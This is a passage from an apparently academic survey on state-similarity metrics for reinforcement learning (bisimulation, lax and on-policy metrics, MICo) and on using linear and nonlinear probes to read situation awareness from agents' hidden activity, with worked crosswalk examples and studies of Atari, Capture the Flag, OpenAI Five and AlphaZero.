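Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a distance:

$$d(s,s')=\max_{a}\Big[c_R\,\big|R(s,a)-R(s',a)\big|+c_T\,K_d\big(P(s,a),P(s',a)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the difference between the rewards that action $a$ earns in the two states. The second compares $P(s,a)$ and $P(s',a)$, the probability distributions over next states. The constant $c_R$ weights immediate rewards, and $c_T$ weights what follows. Ferns and colleagues suggest $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ as natural choices. Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, the distance comes from the action with the largest difference, even if no sensible agent would take it. Two states have a distance of zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

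$K_d$ is the *Kantorovich distance*, also known as the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability from state $u$ to state $v$ adds the amount moved times $d(u,v)$, and $K_d$ is the smallest possible total. For example, the pedestrian who always crosses has all her probability on crossing, and the hesitant one has 0.8 on crossing and 0.2 on leaving. To turn the second distribution into the first, 0.2 has to move from leaving to crossing. If those states are 0.5 apart, $K_d$ is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. When each action leads to a single certain state, as in the three-state crosswalk, $K_d$ is the distance between the two next states.

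The distance $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, so it has to be computed in rounds. Let $c_R$ and $c_T$ both be 0.5, and start with all distances at zero. In round one only the rewards count. Driving earns 1 when the pedestrian is leaving and 0 otherwise, so leaving is 0.5 away from each of the other states, and those two are 0 apart. In round two, approaching and crossing have next states that are now 0.5 apart, which makes them 0.25 apart themselves. The same 0.25 raises the distance between approaching and leaving to 0.75. A further round changes nothing, and the final distances come out as follows:

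| Pair | Driving on | Braking | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching, crossing | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Crossing, leaving | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Approaching, leaving | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.75 |

Approaching and crossing have the same best action and the same rewards, so their distance of 0.25 comes entirely from what happens next. Exact bisimulation puts the hesitant pedestrian in a separate group from the one who always crosses, but the distance between them is only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

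Now suppose each pedestrian may wear a red or a grey coat, and the coat affects neither the rewards nor what she does. Let $x$ be the distance between leaving in red and leaving in grey. The rewards match and each state leads to itself, so $x = 0.5x$, and $x$ must be 0. Crossing in red and crossing in grey lead to those two states, so the distance between them is also 0, and the same is true of approaching. The coat is a *nuisance feature*, a feature of the input that makes no difference to the task. This follows from the MDP's rewards and transitions, not from the fact that the feature is a colour. If a school uniform made a pedestrian more likely to run, the distance between states with and without the uniform would be above zero.

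Kastner (2022) explains in *State similarity metrics in reinforcement learning* that when $c_R$ is 1 and $c_T$ is γ, the best achievable returns from two states never differ by more than the distance between them. For the crosswalk, this choice of $c_R$ doubles every distance. Approaching and crossing are then 0.5 apart, and their returns of 1.25 and 1.5 differ by 0.25, which is within the limit.

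The sizes of the distances depend heavily on the weights. With $c_R$ at 0.01 and $c_T$ at 0.99, crossing is 0.01 from leaving and 0.0099 from approaching. These distances are almost equal, whereas with equal weights one was twice the other. A researcher who tests whether a network's hidden activity reproduces these proportions is therefore partly testing for a choice of constants. Whether a distance is zero doesn't depend on the weights, as long as both are positive and $c_T$ is below 1.

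At $c_T = 1$, which would give the distant future full weight, the equation for the coats becomes $x = x$, and any number solves it. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, avoid this by defining the distance as the value of a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action that might reveal a difference in reward. A matcher answers with an action in the other state and pairs up the possible next states, and play continues from there. The distance is the total of the reward differences when both play as well as possible. In the coat example, the challenger never finds a difference, so the distance is again 0. In some MDPs, however, the total grows without limit.

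### Matching actions as well as states

The bisimulation metric requires two states to match under the same action, but in the game just described the matcher may answer with a different one. This difference matters for mirror images. Suppose the car can also steer left or right, and earns 0.8 for steering behind a crossing pedestrian and 0 for steering in front of her. To pass behind her, it has to steer left if she comes from the left and right if she comes from the right. The rewards for steering left in the two scenes differ by 0.8, so with equal weights the metric puts the scenes at least 0.4 apart, even though most people would call them mirror images of the same situation.

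Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built a theory of abstraction on *MDP homomorphisms*, which allow for this. A homomorphism maps an MDP onto a smaller one. It has a function $f$ that maps states to states and, for each state $s$, a function $g_s$ that relabels the actions. Writing $\bar R$ and $\bar P$ for the rewards and transitions of the smaller MDP, it requires:

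$$\bar R\big(f(s),g_s(a)\big)=R(s,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar P\big(\bar s\mid f(s),g_s(a)\big)=P\big(f^{-1}(\bar s)\mid s,a\big)$$

Here $f^{-1}(\bar s)$ is the set of original states that $f$ maps to $\bar s$. $f$ can map the two mirror-image scenes to a single state, and $g_s$ can map "left" in one and "right" in the other to the same action, "steer behind her". If the actions need no relabelling, the conditions reduce to bisimulation.

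The corresponding distance is the *lax bisimulation metric*, which compares each action in one state with its closest match in the other. It is never larger than the original metric. In the two-action crosswalk, it halves all three distances, to 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375. For instance, driving past a leaving pedestrian earns 1, and its closest match while she is crossing is braking, which earns 0.5. Approaching and crossing still count as different situations.

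Mirror images complicate Salfinger's test. A steering network has to steer in opposite directions for a scene and its mirror image, so its hidden activity can't be identical for both all the way to the output. A fair test would check whether a consistent transformation turns the activity for one image into the activity for the other, or whether both share a part that represents the pedestrian's progress across the road.

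### When the agent cannot see the state

The definitions so far compare states, but a single observation, such as a still from Breakout, may not reveal the state. The natural unit of comparison is therefore the *history*, the full sequence of observations and actions up to now. But histories never repeat. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that when an agent starts without a known set of states, each history is a unique state and there are infinitely many, so the agent has to group them to learn anything.

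A common answer is that two histories are equivalent if they support the same predictions about the future, for every way the agent might act. If a pedestrian's hesitation at the kerb ten seconds ago has no bearing on what she will do now, histories with and without it are equivalent. Two Breakout histories that end in the same frame are not equivalent if the ball is rising in one and falling in the other, because the ball's next position will differ.

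Whether two inputs count as the same situation depends on what the agent has to predict. If it has to predict every future pixel, two scenes that differ only in the color of a pedestrian's coat are different situations, because a red coat now predicts red pixels later. If it has to predict only the average rewards from each fixed sequence of actions, it can miss differences that matter for choosing actions. For example, two pedestrians might each have a one-half probability of stepping out, but one always looks at the car first if she is going to wait, while the other gives no sign. Any fixed sequence of driving and braking earns the same average rewards with both. But a driver who can react will do better with the first pedestrian, because he can drive on when she looks and brake when she doesn't.

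Bisimulation handles both cases if we treat each history as a state. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are then equivalent if every action has the same expected reward after both, and $P(C\mid h,a)=P(C\mid h',a)$ for every action $a$ and every group $C$ of equivalent histories. Histories that differ only in the coats are equivalent because the coats never affect a reward. The look still matters because it moves the agent into a different group, in which driving on is safe.

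Vereecken and colleagues build their abstraction from predictions of *outcomes*, which they define as features of the environment that matter for reward but are not specific to any one task. They prove that the abstraction allows optimal transfer between "plannable" MDPs, their term for MDPs in which an agent does no better by reacting to new states than by following a fixed plan. This condition excludes cases like the pedestrian who looks at the car.

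In practice, most networks, like DQN, get only a short stack of recent frames, and researchers treat the stack as the state. If a pedestrian walked behind a parked van before the oldest frame in the stack, the input is the same as if nobody were behind the van. No network that sees only the stack could tell the two cases apart, however well it learned, so it would be wrong for a test to count this as a failure of situation assessment.

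### Metrics that follow the agent's own policy

The original metric is difficult to use with images. According to Kastner, the computation it requires is proportional to the fifth power of the number of states, and the method needs the exact rewards and transition probabilities. The maximum over actions adds to the difficulty, especially when the actions are continuous, like steering angles. The maximum also makes the metric pessimistic. If one stretch of road had a wall beside it and another had a hedge, the two would count as different because the car could choose to drive into them.

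*On-policy* metrics consider only what the agent actually does. For a policy π, let $r^\pi_s$ be the average reward in state $s$ and $P^\pi_s$ the distribution over next states:

$$d^{\pi}(s,s')=\big|r^{\pi}_{s}-r^{\pi}_{s'}\big|+\gamma\,K_{d^{\pi}}\big(P^{\pi}_{s},P^{\pi}_{s'}\big)$$

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a training method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). DBC takes pairs of observations from the agent's experience and computes an *encoding* of each, the list of numbers produced by an early part of the network. It then adjusts the network so that the distance between the two encodings approaches the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next encodings. The policy improves at the same time, so the target distances keep changing.

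At the crosswalk, a car that always brakes earns 0.5 in every state, so all three on-policy distances are 0 and the metric treats leaving and crossing as the same situation. This describes that policy accurately, since its returns are the same from every state. But the guarantee now covers only the policy's own returns, not the best achievable ones. An encoder that matched this metric perfectly would erase the distinction the car needs to learn to drive on. A complete collapse is unlikely in DBC, because training the value estimates also shapes the encoder and exploration makes the car drive sometimes. A milder version does seem to occur, since *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* traces faults in the learned encodings partly to environments where rewards are rare.

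On-policy metrics can also separate states that should count as the same. Kastner notes that two bisimilar states need not be equivalent under a given policy, because the policy may act differently in them. Suppose a faulty controller brakes for crossing pedestrians in red coats but drives on for those in grey. It earns 0.5 in one case and 0 in the other, so its on-policy metric separates the two cases. A researcher who used that metric to test the controller would conclude that its sensitivity to coat colour was correct. The original metric avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the controller does.

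The *MICo distance*, which Kastner developed with Pablo Samuel Castro and others, goes a step further and replaces the Kantorovich distance with a plain average:

$$U^{\pi}(s,s')=\big|r^{\pi}_{s}-r^{\pi}_{s'}\big|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^{\pi}(u,u')\big]$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are next states drawn independently from $P^\pi_s$ and $P^\pi_{s'}$. An agent can estimate this distance from its own experience, without searching for the pairing of next states that minimizes their average distance. But a state can have a nonzero distance from itself. Suppose an approaching pedestrian is equally likely to cross or to turn back and leave, and the car follows the best policy. The car earns 0.5 in the crossing state and 1 in the leaving state, and both lead to leaving, so they are 0.5 apart. Two next states drawn independently from the approaching state differ half the time, so with γ at 0.5 its distance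 from itself is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Two pictures of the same unpredictable scene would therefore count as slightly different situations. The Kantorovich distance avoids this by pairing each outcome with itself.

*Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) shows that DBC's practical estimates have the same flaw, because they sample the two actions independently, and corrects it by using the same random numbers for both states. The paper also covers a metric that compares actions instead of rewards, so two states match if the best policy would take the same actions from then on. This is stricter than requiring only the same best action now. The car brakes twice before driving on from the approaching state but only once from the crossing state, so this metric separates the two.

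### Which definition an agent ought to satisfy

The argument for a coarse definition is that an agent only has to act. At the crosswalk, two groups are enough, one for a pedestrian who is approaching or crossing and another for one who is leaving, because braking in the first and driving in the second is the best possible policy. Jong and Stone argued in 2005 for ignoring a feature whenever the best action doesn't depend on it. They objected that comparing rewards and transitions requires the true model of the environment. Coarse groups also speed up learning, because what the agent learns about one member applies to all of them. A skill like unlocking a door can therefore carry over to doors of any colour.

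The junction with the toll is one reply to this, because coarse groups that are adequate for storing a good policy may be inadequate for finding it. A change of task is a stronger reply. Suppose the car gets a horn and earns a reward for warning pedestrians who are about to step out, but not those already on the road. The car now needs different actions for approaching and crossing pedestrians. Vereecken and colleagues prove that if an abstraction merges two states, every policy based on it has to act identically in both, so further training on top of the merged groups could not solve the new task. The agent would have to learn the distinction again from its input, whereas an agent whose representation satisfied bisimulation for the old task would already have it.

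The word "transfer" causes some confusion in this dispute because coarse groups help transfer a behaviour to more states, while fine groups help transfer a representation to more tasks. Ideally, groups would be as coarse as possible without losing anything a later task will need. Walsh and colleagues proposed the cautious rule of keeping any feature that is relevant in at least one of a set of sample tasks. In their example, a grid world with a position, a colour and a counter, the relevant features depended on the criterion. If the value of every action had to match, the colour was relevant, because the cost of one action depended on it. If only the best action and its value had to match, position was enough. If only the best action had to match, the rule kept just one of the two position coordinates, and planning with that coordinate alone gave poor policies.

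Bisimulation can't guarantee transfer to every task either, because its groups depend on the rewards. If the car becomes a taxi that has to pick up a passenger in a red coat, coat colour becomes part of the situation, and an agent that had learned to ignore it would have to relearn its representation. No definition can exclude nuisance features and also keep everything that every possible task might need. The metric in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares states from different MDPs, but computing it still requires knowing or estimating the rewards and transitions of both.

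An existing network's training objective determines the minimum set of distinctions it has to make. A DQN network that has learned the correct action values has to distinguish approaching from crossing in every layer, because braking has a value of 1.25 in one and 1.5 in the other, and later layers can't restore a distinction that an earlier one has lost. A network that outputs only an action doesn't have to distinguish them. If it merges the two, it fails a test based on bisimulation but may still drive perfectly. That failure matters only to someone who has claimed that the network represents what will happen next or who plans to reuse it for another task. Neither objective prevents a network from also keeping irrelevant details, such as the colour of every coat, and doing its job equally well.

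## Reading situations out of hidden activity

Researchers need experiments to find out which distinctions a particular network makes. The most common experiment is to train a probe on the network's hidden activity.

### How to train a probe

Suppose researchers want to test whether a driving network represents that a pedestrian is approaching a crosswalk. They let the network drive a simulated car and record the activity of one hidden layer at each moment $t$ as a list of numbers, $h_t$. They also use the simulator's ground-truth state to label each moment, with $y_t=1$ if a pedestrian is approaching and $y_t=0$ if not. The network never receives these labels, and its weights stay fixed.

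The usual probe is a *logistic regression*:

$$\hat{y}_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_t+b)}}$$

A *linear* probe multiplies each number in $h_t$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability. It is called linear because it combines these numbers only by weighting and adding them. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

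The researchers then test the probe on *held-out* episodes, which they did not use for fitting. They have to hold out whole episodes rather than scattered frames because two frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so a probe that had memorised one would get the other right too.

A common score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random moment labeled 1 than to a random moment labeled 0. For example, a probe might give 0.9 and 0.4 to two moments when a pedestrian is approaching, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two moments when nobody is. The approaching moment has the higher probability in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is less informative when an event is rare. If pedestrians approach in 2% of moments, a probe that always outputs "no"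 is 98% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

### Probes for object positions

In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) built a set of probing tests for 22 Atari games. The console has only 128 bytes of memory, and they used commented copies of the games' code to work out which byte stores what. This gave them 308 labels, more than 60% of which are object positions. Many of the rest are scores, clocks, or the presence of a single brick or bowling pin.

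They trained networks without reward in several ways, froze them, and fitted a linear probe for each label on 35,000 frames. Their own method, ST-DIM, trains a network to tell whether an image patch and a frame come from consecutive moments. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

| Label | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | ST-DIM | Network trained on the labels |
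|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, such as balls | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| The player's own position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Average over games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The untrained network, with random weights, scored higher on average than a network trained to compress and reconstruct whole screens, which scored 0.40. Random filters still turn different images into different numbers, which a probe can learn to interpret. If a trained agent scored 0.44, that would therefore not be evidence that it had learned anything about where objects are.

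Averages can also hide large differences between variables. In Boxing, a probe on a network trained with one of the other methods could read the clock with an F1 of 0.79, but the boxers' positions with at most 0.19. The clock changes predictably, so a network can use it to match up frames without encoding what the boxers are doing.

None of these networks chose actions, so the results concern what each kind of training captures rather than what a policy represents. The labels also mostly belong to Endsley's first level, perception. To see how a probe for a relation differs, suppose a layer in a Pong agent contains the heights of the ball and the paddle. A linear probe can subtract one from the other, so it will recover "the ball is above the paddle" even if the agent never compares them. "The ball is level with the paddle" is harder to recover because the difference has to be close to zero,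 and a linear probe, which applies a single cut-off to a weighted sum, can't pick out a middle band. If a linear probe succeeds on that label, the network must have computed part of the relation itself. It may have done so by accident, as an untrained network can, so the comparison with random weights matters here too.

### Flags, bases and teammates

One of the most detailed sets of probes for relations and events comes from work on DeepMind's Capture the Flag agent. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. A team scores by carrying the other team's flag to its own base while its own flag is there. A player who is tagged while carrying a flag drops it, and the flag is then *stray* until someone touches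 it. When both flags are stray, neither team can score until a player recovers one, so this is a situation in the full sense, defined by relations and by what can happen next.

The agent received first-person images of 84 by 84 pixels, and the maps changed from game to game. Its network was *recurrent*, meaning it carried hidden activity from one moment to the next, so the activity could contain information about things no longer in view.

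Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag, whether its teammate had recently been in view, and whether it was about to enter the other team's base. They asked each question at five time offsets, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. They then fitted a logistic regression for each feature on 4.5 million moments of play, weighted so that "yes" and "no" counted equally. They split the episodes into three parts and tested on each part in turn, after fitting on the other two.

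The probe for "both flags are stray" reached an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained only against itself. An AUC of 91% means that the probe ranked a randomly chosen moment with both flags stray above a randomly chosen moment without 91% of the time. It doesn't measure how often the agent recognised the situation. The self-play agent also had a simpler network and a fixed reward scheme, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of playing against varied opponents. The first agent's activity encoded the past particularly well.

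Jaderberg and colleagues repeated the probes during training to track the order in which information became decodable. Features about the agent's own base came first, followed by those about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. Immediately useful information about flags came before information about tagging or the teammate's situation. Training never rewarded the agent for answering questions about these features.

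A single unit was enough to detect some features. The researchers looked for the unit that best separated "yes" from "no" with one cut-off, and called it distinctly selective if it was right in more than 97% of moments over 100 games. One unit was active when the agent's teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise. After 45,000 training games, this information was spread over many units, and by about 200,000 games it was concentrated in that one. The 97% criterion is easier to meet for rare events, because a unit that never responded would pass if the teammate held the flag less than 3% of the time.

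The researchers also mapped the agent's hidden activity with *t-SNE*, a method that plots long lists of numbers as points on a page and tends to place similar lists close together. When they coloured each point by the state of the game, the colours formed clusters matching combinations of flag status, room type, and whether the agent was waiting to re-enter the game after being tagged. The self-play agent's map was noticeably less orderly.

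One objection to these results is that the input may already contain the information read out of the hidden activity. The indoor maps have red walls in the red base, blue walls in the blue base, grey walls in empty rooms and yellow walls in corridors, so a cluster that seems to represent a type of room could instead represent a wall colour. The screen also shows the player's flag status. In one sequence, a unit that encoded whether an opponent was holding the flag was sensitive first to the flag carrier and then, after the flag returned to its base, to the on-screen information.

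Tracking a flag by reading a status display is closer to perception than to comprehension. A probe on the images themselves would have helped to separate the two. Jaderberg and colleagues compared their agent with an untrained copy and with the self-play agent, and the second comparison partly makes up for the missing probe. The self-play agent had the same display on its screen, but its probe for stray flags did much worse, so the display alone can't account for the 91%.

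### Predicting events in Dota 2

The probes for Capture the Flag predicted events a second or two ahead at most. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) tried to decode events more than a minute in the future. OpenAI Five is a set of five recurrent networks that play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 40 minutes.

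The system does not receive pixels. For most attributes of the game, such as an item or an action, it looks up an *embedding*, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Raiman and colleagues compared embeddings by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity across pairs stayed at about 0.03 throughout training. Pairs that the researchers had listed beforehand as similar in function became more alike within about 5,000 training steps and levelled off after about 30,000.

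Raiman and colleagues take similar embeddings as evidence that the agent learned "situational similarity across actions", but each embedding represents an item rather than a whole scene. Two healing items might have almost the same embedding because they do the same thing, and each keeps that embedding whether its owner is close to death or in perfect health. A driving network could have near-identical embeddings for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" without representing whether either is about to enter the road. Similar embeddings suggest that the network treats two items as interchangeable. To find a shared representation of situations, researchers would have to compare the hidden activity the network computes from whole scenes.

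The second experiment did use such activity. Raiman and colleagues trained *hidden state decoders*, small neural networks that predict future events from the agent's recurrent activity. The events included the agent destroying an enemy tower and the enemy destroying a building on the agent's side. The label for an event was:

$$y_t=\max(\gamma\,y_{t+1},\,x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is $1-1/900$. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks slightly with each step further back. It is about 0.61 at 450 steps (roughly a minute) before the event. If the event never comes, the label is 0.

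The labels depend on what happens later in the game, but OpenAI Five trained on 34-second slices without waiting for games to finish. The researchers therefore used the decoder's current prediction as the label at the end of each slice and worked backwards from it to label earlier moments. DQN uses the same method to compute its training target.

Raiman and colleagues used 4,000 held-out games to choose a threshold for turning the decoders' predictions into yes-or-no answers, then tested the decoders on 1,000 games of self-play. Enemy objectives became steadily easier to predict as the agent trained, while predictions of the team's own objectives were best about a fifth of the way through training. They report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. These lead times are based on the earliest correct prediction of each event, so they show how early a decoder can be right, but not how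 often it is right that early.

In one game against the world champions, the decoder predicted that the agent's team would attack a tower. When an enemy character came to defend it, the decoder stopped predicting that the attack would continue. This could mean that the agent had a plan and dropped it. It could equally mean that the hidden activity represented the current position of both teams, and the decoder had learned that defended towers rarely fall.

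The same ambiguity affects any prediction of a future event. If $b_t(s)$ is the probability that the environment is in state $s$, given the history so far, then:

$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{history})=\sum_s b_t(s)\,P(\text{event}\mid s)$$

The last factor is the probability that the event follows from $s$ if all players act as they usually do. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers in games of chance, uses this kind of identity to explain why linear probes can predict future events. The prediction is a weighted sum of beliefs about the present, so a linear probe can supply the weights if the network encodes those beliefs.

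The crosswalk example shows that this requires little planning. A car that only reacts will brake while a pedestrian is approaching or crossing and drive once she is leaving. A probe that detects "approaching" can then correctly predict that the car will drive on in two steps, even though the car's network represents nothing about its later actions. The decoders' success at predicting enemy objectives supports this too, since an agent doesn't plan the destruction of its own buildings. Raiman and colleagues showed that the hidden activity contains information about how the game is likely to develop, which is relevant to Endsley's third level, projection. But they did not compare their decoders with ones that received the game's current attributes directly, so it is unclear how much of the forecasting the agent's network did, rather than the decoders.

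### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess programs, like Go programs, don't have to detect anything, so their hidden activity offers a cleaner test of comprehension. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible moves. The paper studied only the network, which estimates the outcome of the game and suggests moves.

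They define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple concept is whether a player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, which is 1 if so and 0 if not. A more complex one is *mobility*, which scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Most of their high-level concepts came from the formula that an older version of the chess engine Stockfish uses to evaluate positions, and they wrote another 116 themselves, including forks and pins.

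The network has 20 layers with 16,384 numbers each. For every layer and many stages of training, McGrath and colleagues fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. They scored continuous concepts by the coefficient of determination:

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar{c})^2}$$

Here $c_m$ is the true value of the concept in position $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction, and $\bar{c}$ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Since the positions were the same throughout, any change in the score had to come from changes in the network.

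Probes could predict many concepts better from AlphaZero's hidden layers than from its input. Many of these concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. The researchers also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from sets of concepts. Material (the pieces each side has) was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only much later.

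McGrath and colleagues point out that a network can make the information in its input easier to extract but can't add to it. They compare this to an image with scrambled pixels, which contains everything the original does but is much harder to understand. King safety is a function of the position, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute it from the board alone. The same is true of any situation that the current observation fully determines. On this view, a linear probe is useful because it can compute so little itself. If it succeeds on hidden activity and fails on the input, the network must have done most of the computation needed to identify the situation.

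### Ruling out other explanations

That argument depends on comparing the same probe on the network's input and on its hidden activity. Some later studies of agents include this comparison. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, compares probes on an agent's activity in the puzzle game Sokoban with probes on the raw observation. But an input baseline can be too easy to beat. AlphaZero's layers have about twice as many numbers as its input, and even with random weights they compute many new combinations of pieces that a probe can use.

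Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, found this problem in practice. They trained small networks to play chess on reduced boards and found that, on a 6 by 6 board, probes could already detect a material advantage and an available checkmate at the start of training. They suggest that this is due to the network's size and its *skip connections*, which copy activity from earlier layers to later ones. If they had probed only the trained network, they would have credited training with something the architecture provided.

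Another worry is that the probe itself has learned the concept. One check is to replace the labels with random ones. McGrath and colleagues included such a control, and Hammersborg and Strümke's probes scored about zero on random labels. But if every position gets its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new positions, so this check mainly guards against mistakes such as overlap between the training and test data. A stricter *control task* uses arbitrary labels that carry over to new examples. For instance, researchers could toss a coin for each possible pair of king squares and give every position with that pair the same label. A probe that did well would have had to learn these arbitrary labels itself, so it might also be learning real concepts itself.

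Such results favour weak probes, but a weak probe can miss information that is there, so its failure doesn't establish that a concept is absent. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then restore it, which it did almost perfectly. Whatever the restored position showed, such as whether White had a queen, must have been present in the 32 numbers. Yet a linear probe reading those numbers became less accurate as training went on, while a small neural network used as a probe recovered the information much better.

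The simplest response is to report results from both linear and neural-network probes. Xinyu Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) did this for IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Breakout and Pong so that an agent can practise in the simulation. Linear probes recovered the positions of objects and the score, and neural-network probes did only slightly better, so the information needed little further processing to read out. However, both networks predict what happens next and don't choose actions, and the reported labels are again mostly perceptual.

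Hidden information poses a different problem because the agent's current input can't contain it. *SkyNet* (2026) describes an agent for a card game in which some cards lie face down. In the basic version of the agent, linear probes for the totals of the hidden cards did no better than predicting the average (no $r^2$ was positive). In a version with extra training objectives, probes on one representation reached an $r^2$ of 0.076 for the player's own hidden cards and 0.168 for the opponent's. *SkyNet* concludes that the basic version discards this information entirely, but a nonlinear probe might still have found it.

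A probe may also succeed by detecting something else that the network has to compute. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives a good example of how to check for this. It tests whether language models track the hidden state of a process that generates their text. A model could instead track only its next-word predictions, which often carry similar information. So the researchers measured, across 40 processes, how much more the probes recovered than those predictions could explain. For one process, the two explanations are linearly equivalent, which means no linear probe could separate them.

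The counterpart for a DQN agent is its value estimates, because these are weighted sums of the activity in its last hidden layer. In the crosswalk example with a discount factor of 0.5, the correct values are as follows:

| Situation | Value of driving on | Value of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Crossing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Leaving | 2 | 1.5 |

A linear probe can pick out each situation from these two numbers alone. It could identify "approaching" from a value of braking below 1.4, and "leaving" from a value of driving above 1.5. All three probes would therefore succeed on the last hidden layer of any network that had learned the values exactly, whether or not the network represented anything about pedestrians. Researchers can test for this by running the same probe on the value estimates. If it does as well there, its success on the hidden layer is no evidence of a representation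 beyond the values. In a richer environment, many situations will share the same values, and a probe that can still tell those situations apart is stronger evidence of such a representation.

### Information that the agent may not use

Even a well-controlled probe measures only what is present in the network. McGrath and colleagues say their method finds correlations between concepts and activity, not causes of behaviour. Pálsson and Björnsson tested how much this matters, using a recent version of Stockfish whose evaluation comes from a neural network. This network learned from games by another chess program, not from reward, but they could use it to measure how much a concept contributes to playing strength.

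They removed every position with a given feature, such as only one side having a pair of bishops, from the training data. They then trained a new network on the rest and had it play 9,000 games against the regular one. Removing the bishop-pair positions lowered the program's rating by 21.7 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, while removing the knight-pair positions lowered it by 10.0. Probes detected the two concepts about equally well in the regular network, so probe accuracy did not reflect that one affected playing strength about twice as much as the other.

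Across the six concepts tested, the correlation between probe accuracy and lost strength was about 0.7, which could easily arise by chance with so few cases. Subtracting an untrained network's probe accuracy hardly changed the correlation. Using the drop in probe accuracy from the regular network to the one retrained without the concept raised it to between 0.83 and 0.92. However, retraining takes a lot of compute, and removing positions can remove other knowledge too.

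*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a sharper separation between hidden activity and behavior in language models trained with reinforcement learning to play a board game. The researchers gave the models boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce. Linear probes distinguished these boards from legal ones with an AUC of 1.00 at every layer, but the models continued with ordinary legal moves, as they did on legal boards. This isn't necessarily a fault, since nothing in training had encouraged the models to treat impossible boards differently.

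In the same study, probes for several properties of the game already scored as high as they could before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that reward did not create those representations. Training mainly changed how prominent the properties were in the activity. The representation of how far the game had progressed became 8.5 times stronger, and the representation of whose turn it was became 17 times weaker. For an agent that starts from a pre-trained model, the relevant baseline is therefore that model before reinforcement learning, not a network with random weights.

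Conversely, an agent can play well even when probes find little sign of a concept that seems important. Hammersborg and Strümke trained a chess agent on a 4 by 5 board, where it learned to play for a draw, the best possible result. Probes found only a weak representation of whether the agent was in check. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected a strong one, because check restricts which moves are legal. They suggest that the small board leaves so few legal moves that the agent hardly needs the concept. The agent may also have encoded check in a form that a linear probe can't read.

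To find out what an agent does with a concept, researchers must also study the agent's behaviour, as a study of the board game Hex did, or change the hidden activity itself. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) objects more broadly that studies of this kind locate concepts without analysing the algorithm the network has learned.

### Looking for concepts without labels

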